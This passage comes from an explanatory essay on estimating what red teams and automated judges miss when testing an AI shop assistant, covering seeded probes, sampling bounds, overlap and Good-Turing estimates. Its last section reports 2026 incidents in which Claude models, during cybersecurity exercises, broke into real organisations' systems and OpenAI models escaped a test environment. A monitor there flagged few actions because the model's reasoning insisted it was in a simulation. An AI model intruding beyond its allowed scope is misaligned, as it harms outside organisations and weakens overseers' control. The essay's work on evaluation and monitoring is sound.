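Mark Becker and colleagues instead scattered the practice cases through the work, as airports do. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. The researchers mixed in 50 extra pictures that always contained one of the two letters, and four-fifths of these contained the same letter. Students found that letter in 79% of the real cases where it appeared, up from 71% without the extra pictures, and false alarms did not increase. For the other letter, the rise from 67% to 70% could have been due to chance.

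In another experiment, some students saw only one of the letters in the extra pictures, and they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had practised most. A team that seeds its queue with insults will therefore probably get better at finding insults, but its score will be very weak evidence of how well it handles certificates.

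Telling reviewers when they have missed a seed seems to help. Becker and colleagues' students found more targets when they got feedback on the extra pictures. But earlier research that Caruso and colleagues describe suggests that feedback on every ordinary case can make people more reluctant to report anything, because they keep learning that they were right to find nothing.

Seeding isn't always the best way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not give higher sensitivity than having two people screen. A red team with two reviewers for each reply might still want seeds to measure how well the reviewers detect failures.

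Some seeds could be strange. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) gave physicians four written radiology reports to interpret, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. The shop could plant a reply that breaks none of its rules but that an attentive reader would question, such as one citing a choking test by a bakery inspector. This comes closer to testing whether people notice the unexpected, but people will start to expect strange seeds after seeing a few.

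### Reading a sample of the unflagged replies

To learn what the automated judge misses, someone has to read a random sample of the replies it passed. If a share *p* of those replies are failures, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is about

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance of seeing no failures is 4.9%. If a reviewer reads 300 replies and all are harmless, the team can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed replies are failures.

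The shop's judge passed 8,727 replies, so a limit of 1% still allows about 87 missed failures. Since the judge caught 85, it might have caught fewer than half of the failures in the run. The table shows how the limit changes with sample size, at two minutes a reply.

| Replies read, all harmless | Reading time | Missed failures, upper limit | Judge's hit rate, lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 hours | 258 | 25% |
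| 300 | 10 hours | 87 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 26 | 77% |

In the example, the judge had missed 15 failures. A random sample of 300 would include none of them 59% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 1,580 replies, which would take 53 hours.

These limits also assume that the reviewer recognises every failure in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 70% of them, the limit after 300 apparently harmless replies rises from 87 missed failures to about 124. If nobody looks up certificate numbers, a plausible fake will pass however many replies the team reads. Checking 100 replies against the shop's records could therefore be more informative than only reading 300.

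The calculation works only if the sample is random. Reading the most suspicious-looking replies will probably turn up more failures per hour, but it won't give an upper limit on how many remain. Even a random sample covers only the replies in the log, so it can't reveal failures that no attack provoked.

### Estimating unseen failures from overlap

When people and an attack generator search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If the two searches find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> failures, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

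*n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

Suppose people find 40 distinct failures, the generator finds 60, and 15 are on both lists. The generator found 15 of the people's 40 failures, or 37.5%. If it also found 37.5% of all failures, the estimated total is 40 × 60 / 15 = 160. The two searches found 85 between them, which leaves about 75 unseen.

This works only if the failures that people found were as easy for the generator to find as the rest. The table shows two ways this assumption can fail.

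| | People find | Generator finds | Both find | Estimated total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches are independent | 40 | 60 | 15 | 160 | 160 |
| Neither can find another 100 failures | 40 | 60 | 15 | 160 | 260 |
| Each specialises | 40 | 60 | 12 | 200 | 100 |

In the second row, both sets of instructions might have left out safety claims. The counts then omit the 100 failures involving safety claims, so the estimate is too low. It will also be too low if both searches find mainly the obvious failures.

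In the third row, half of the 100 failures appear only in long conversations and the other half after a single message. People find 35 of the first half and 5 of the second, while the generator finds 10 of the first and all 50 of the second. Their searches are independent within each half, but they share only 12 findings overall. The estimated total is therefore 200, twice the real one, which implies that 112 failures remain unseen when only 12 do.

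A red team may well have both problems at once, and they don't reliably cancel out. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the overlap, and would be 240 with 10 shared failures instead of 15, or 120 with 20. The overlap depends on judgments such as whether an invented certificate for a toy and one for a car seat are the same failure, and a few such judgments could double the estimate. With no overlap, as with the two test programs that found 24 failures between them, the formula gives no finite estimate.

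A team could still use the formula as a warning. If two searches with different instructions overlap very little, more failures probably remain, or the searches find different kinds of failures and the team needs both. A large overlap is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that few failures remain or that both searches miss the same ones.

### The chance that the next finding is new

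A single search can also give a clue to what it has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method that uses the kinds of thing that have turned up only once. If a team has made *n* findings, and *f*<sub>1</sub> kinds of failure appear among them exactly once, the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is approximately

*f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

Suppose the shop's 85 findings include 80 insults, two leaked addresses and three failures that are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is then about 3 in 85, or 3.5%. If every kind had appeared several times, the estimate would be zero, because a search that was still turning up new kinds would probably have turned up some of them only once.

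*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies methods of this sort to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input is like an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the code or the error it causes.

If a search has found no errors, an input that caused one would belong to a new species, so the chance of an error can't be higher than the chance of finding a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as an upper bound for this reason. To apply it to the assistant, the shop would have to sort harmless replies into kinds too. If the sorting software grouped fake certificates with genuine ones, a fake would not count as a new kind and the bound would not cover it.

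Ecologists usually try to take samples that represent the forest, but many fuzzers choose new inputs based on what earlier ones found. Böhme tested the estimates on such a fuzzer, running it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably little bias and improved with more inputs, but Böhme still lists adaptive searching as a problem that needs better methods.

Attack generators adapt too, and they tend to repeat what works. If the shop's generator produced another 720 insults and nothing else, the estimated chance that the next finding would be a new kind of failure would fall from 3.5% to 0.4%, even though the team would have learned nothing about the assistant's other faults. The estimate applies only to that search, so a low value may only mean that the generator has stopped varying its attacks.

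The share of findings that are the only ones of their kind can still help a team decide where to spend its time. If a person explores for an eight-hour day and makes ten findings, four of them the only ones of their kind, the next finding has about a 40% chance of being new. Another day of exploring might produce up to four new kinds of failure, while another night of the generator might produce up to three and leave people with 42 hours of flagged replies to read. The 40% is very rough with only ten findings, but a team that kept these counts for a few months could make the comparison with more confidence.

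### Withholding a category

A more direct way to test whether a team can notice an unfamiliar kind of failure is to have it test a system with a known fault that it hasn't been told about. Suppose an old version of the shop's assistant is known to invent certificates. Somebody outside the red team removes every reference to certificates from the generator's goals and examples, the judge's rubric and the reviewers' instructions. The team then tests the old version as if it were new. The shop has already withdrawn this version, so the test doesn't expose customers to the fault. The test only works if the testers don't already know about the fault, so the shop may have to use recent recruits or borrow people from another team.

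Afterwards, the organiser checks three things:

- whether any attack provoked a fake certificate
- whether the judge flagged one, for any reason
- whether a person reported one

If the log contains 30 fake certificates and the judge flagged none, better attacks would not have helped. If the judge flagged two for unrelated reasons and the reviewers dismissed both, the reviewers had a chance to notice the fault but missed it. If no attack triggered a fake certificate, the test did not measure whether the reviewers could detect one.

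The team could also compare people who write attacks with people who only review them, or repeat the test with different hidden faults before and after it automates more of the work. Either comparison would be a more direct test of whether automation weakens human judgment than counting findings. For a fair comparison, each group would need the same amount of time and a way to report problems that fit no category.

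One hidden category isn't enough to judge a team, because a team that notices half of all unfamiliar failures would pass half the time. Even with ten hidden categories, a team that noticed seven would have a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93% for its detection rate. The test can also make a team look better than it is, because somebody has already recognised each hidden fault. A language-model judge may detect forged certificates because its training data described them, even if its rubric doesn't mention them. That ability is useful, but it may not extend to a failure that nobody has described.

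Psychologists have run experiments similar to the human part of this test. In the gorilla experiments, researchers didn't tell people to look for a gorilla and counted how many noticed it. Becker and colleagues told students to look for a letter but left it out of the practice pictures. Neither experiment included an attack generator or an automated judge, so they can't show how well a whole red team would do.

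### How Anthropic found the 2026 intrusions

A case from 2026 resembles an unplanned test with a withheld category. Several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

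Nobody found the intrusions through routine review. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its records two days later and had identified three incidents by the following day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

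The evidence had therefore been in the records for about three months, and people found it in about a day once they had a description of what to look for. This case differs from that of the radiologists and the gorilla because it isn't clear that anyone had looked at the relevant records and missed the problem. Anthropic says it and the partner who built the exercises could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

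The company's search was incomplete even though it knew what to look for. An AI agent that helped search about 141,000 test runs missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff discovered these in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents and no others as serious. The known incidents worked like seeded failures, but there were only four. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four were also of one general kind, so finding them again is weak evidence about other kinds of failure in the records.

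When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, one flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the most serious case. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which apparently misled the monitor. The same monitor flagged about 50% when it wasn't shown the model's reasoning. Giving a judge more to read can therefore make it worse at recognising a failure.

People also had to work out what kind of failure they had found. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

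The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a separate incident in its own testing in a different way. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given AI agents access to the open internet. General monitoring then picked up unusual network traffic, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That kind of monitoring can catch a failure nobody has described in advance, as long as the failure changes something the monitor measures. At the shop, software could flag any reply containing a type of reference number that the assistant had never used before. This would raise some false alarms, but it could alert a reviewer to the first invented certificate even though the rubric didn't mention certificates.
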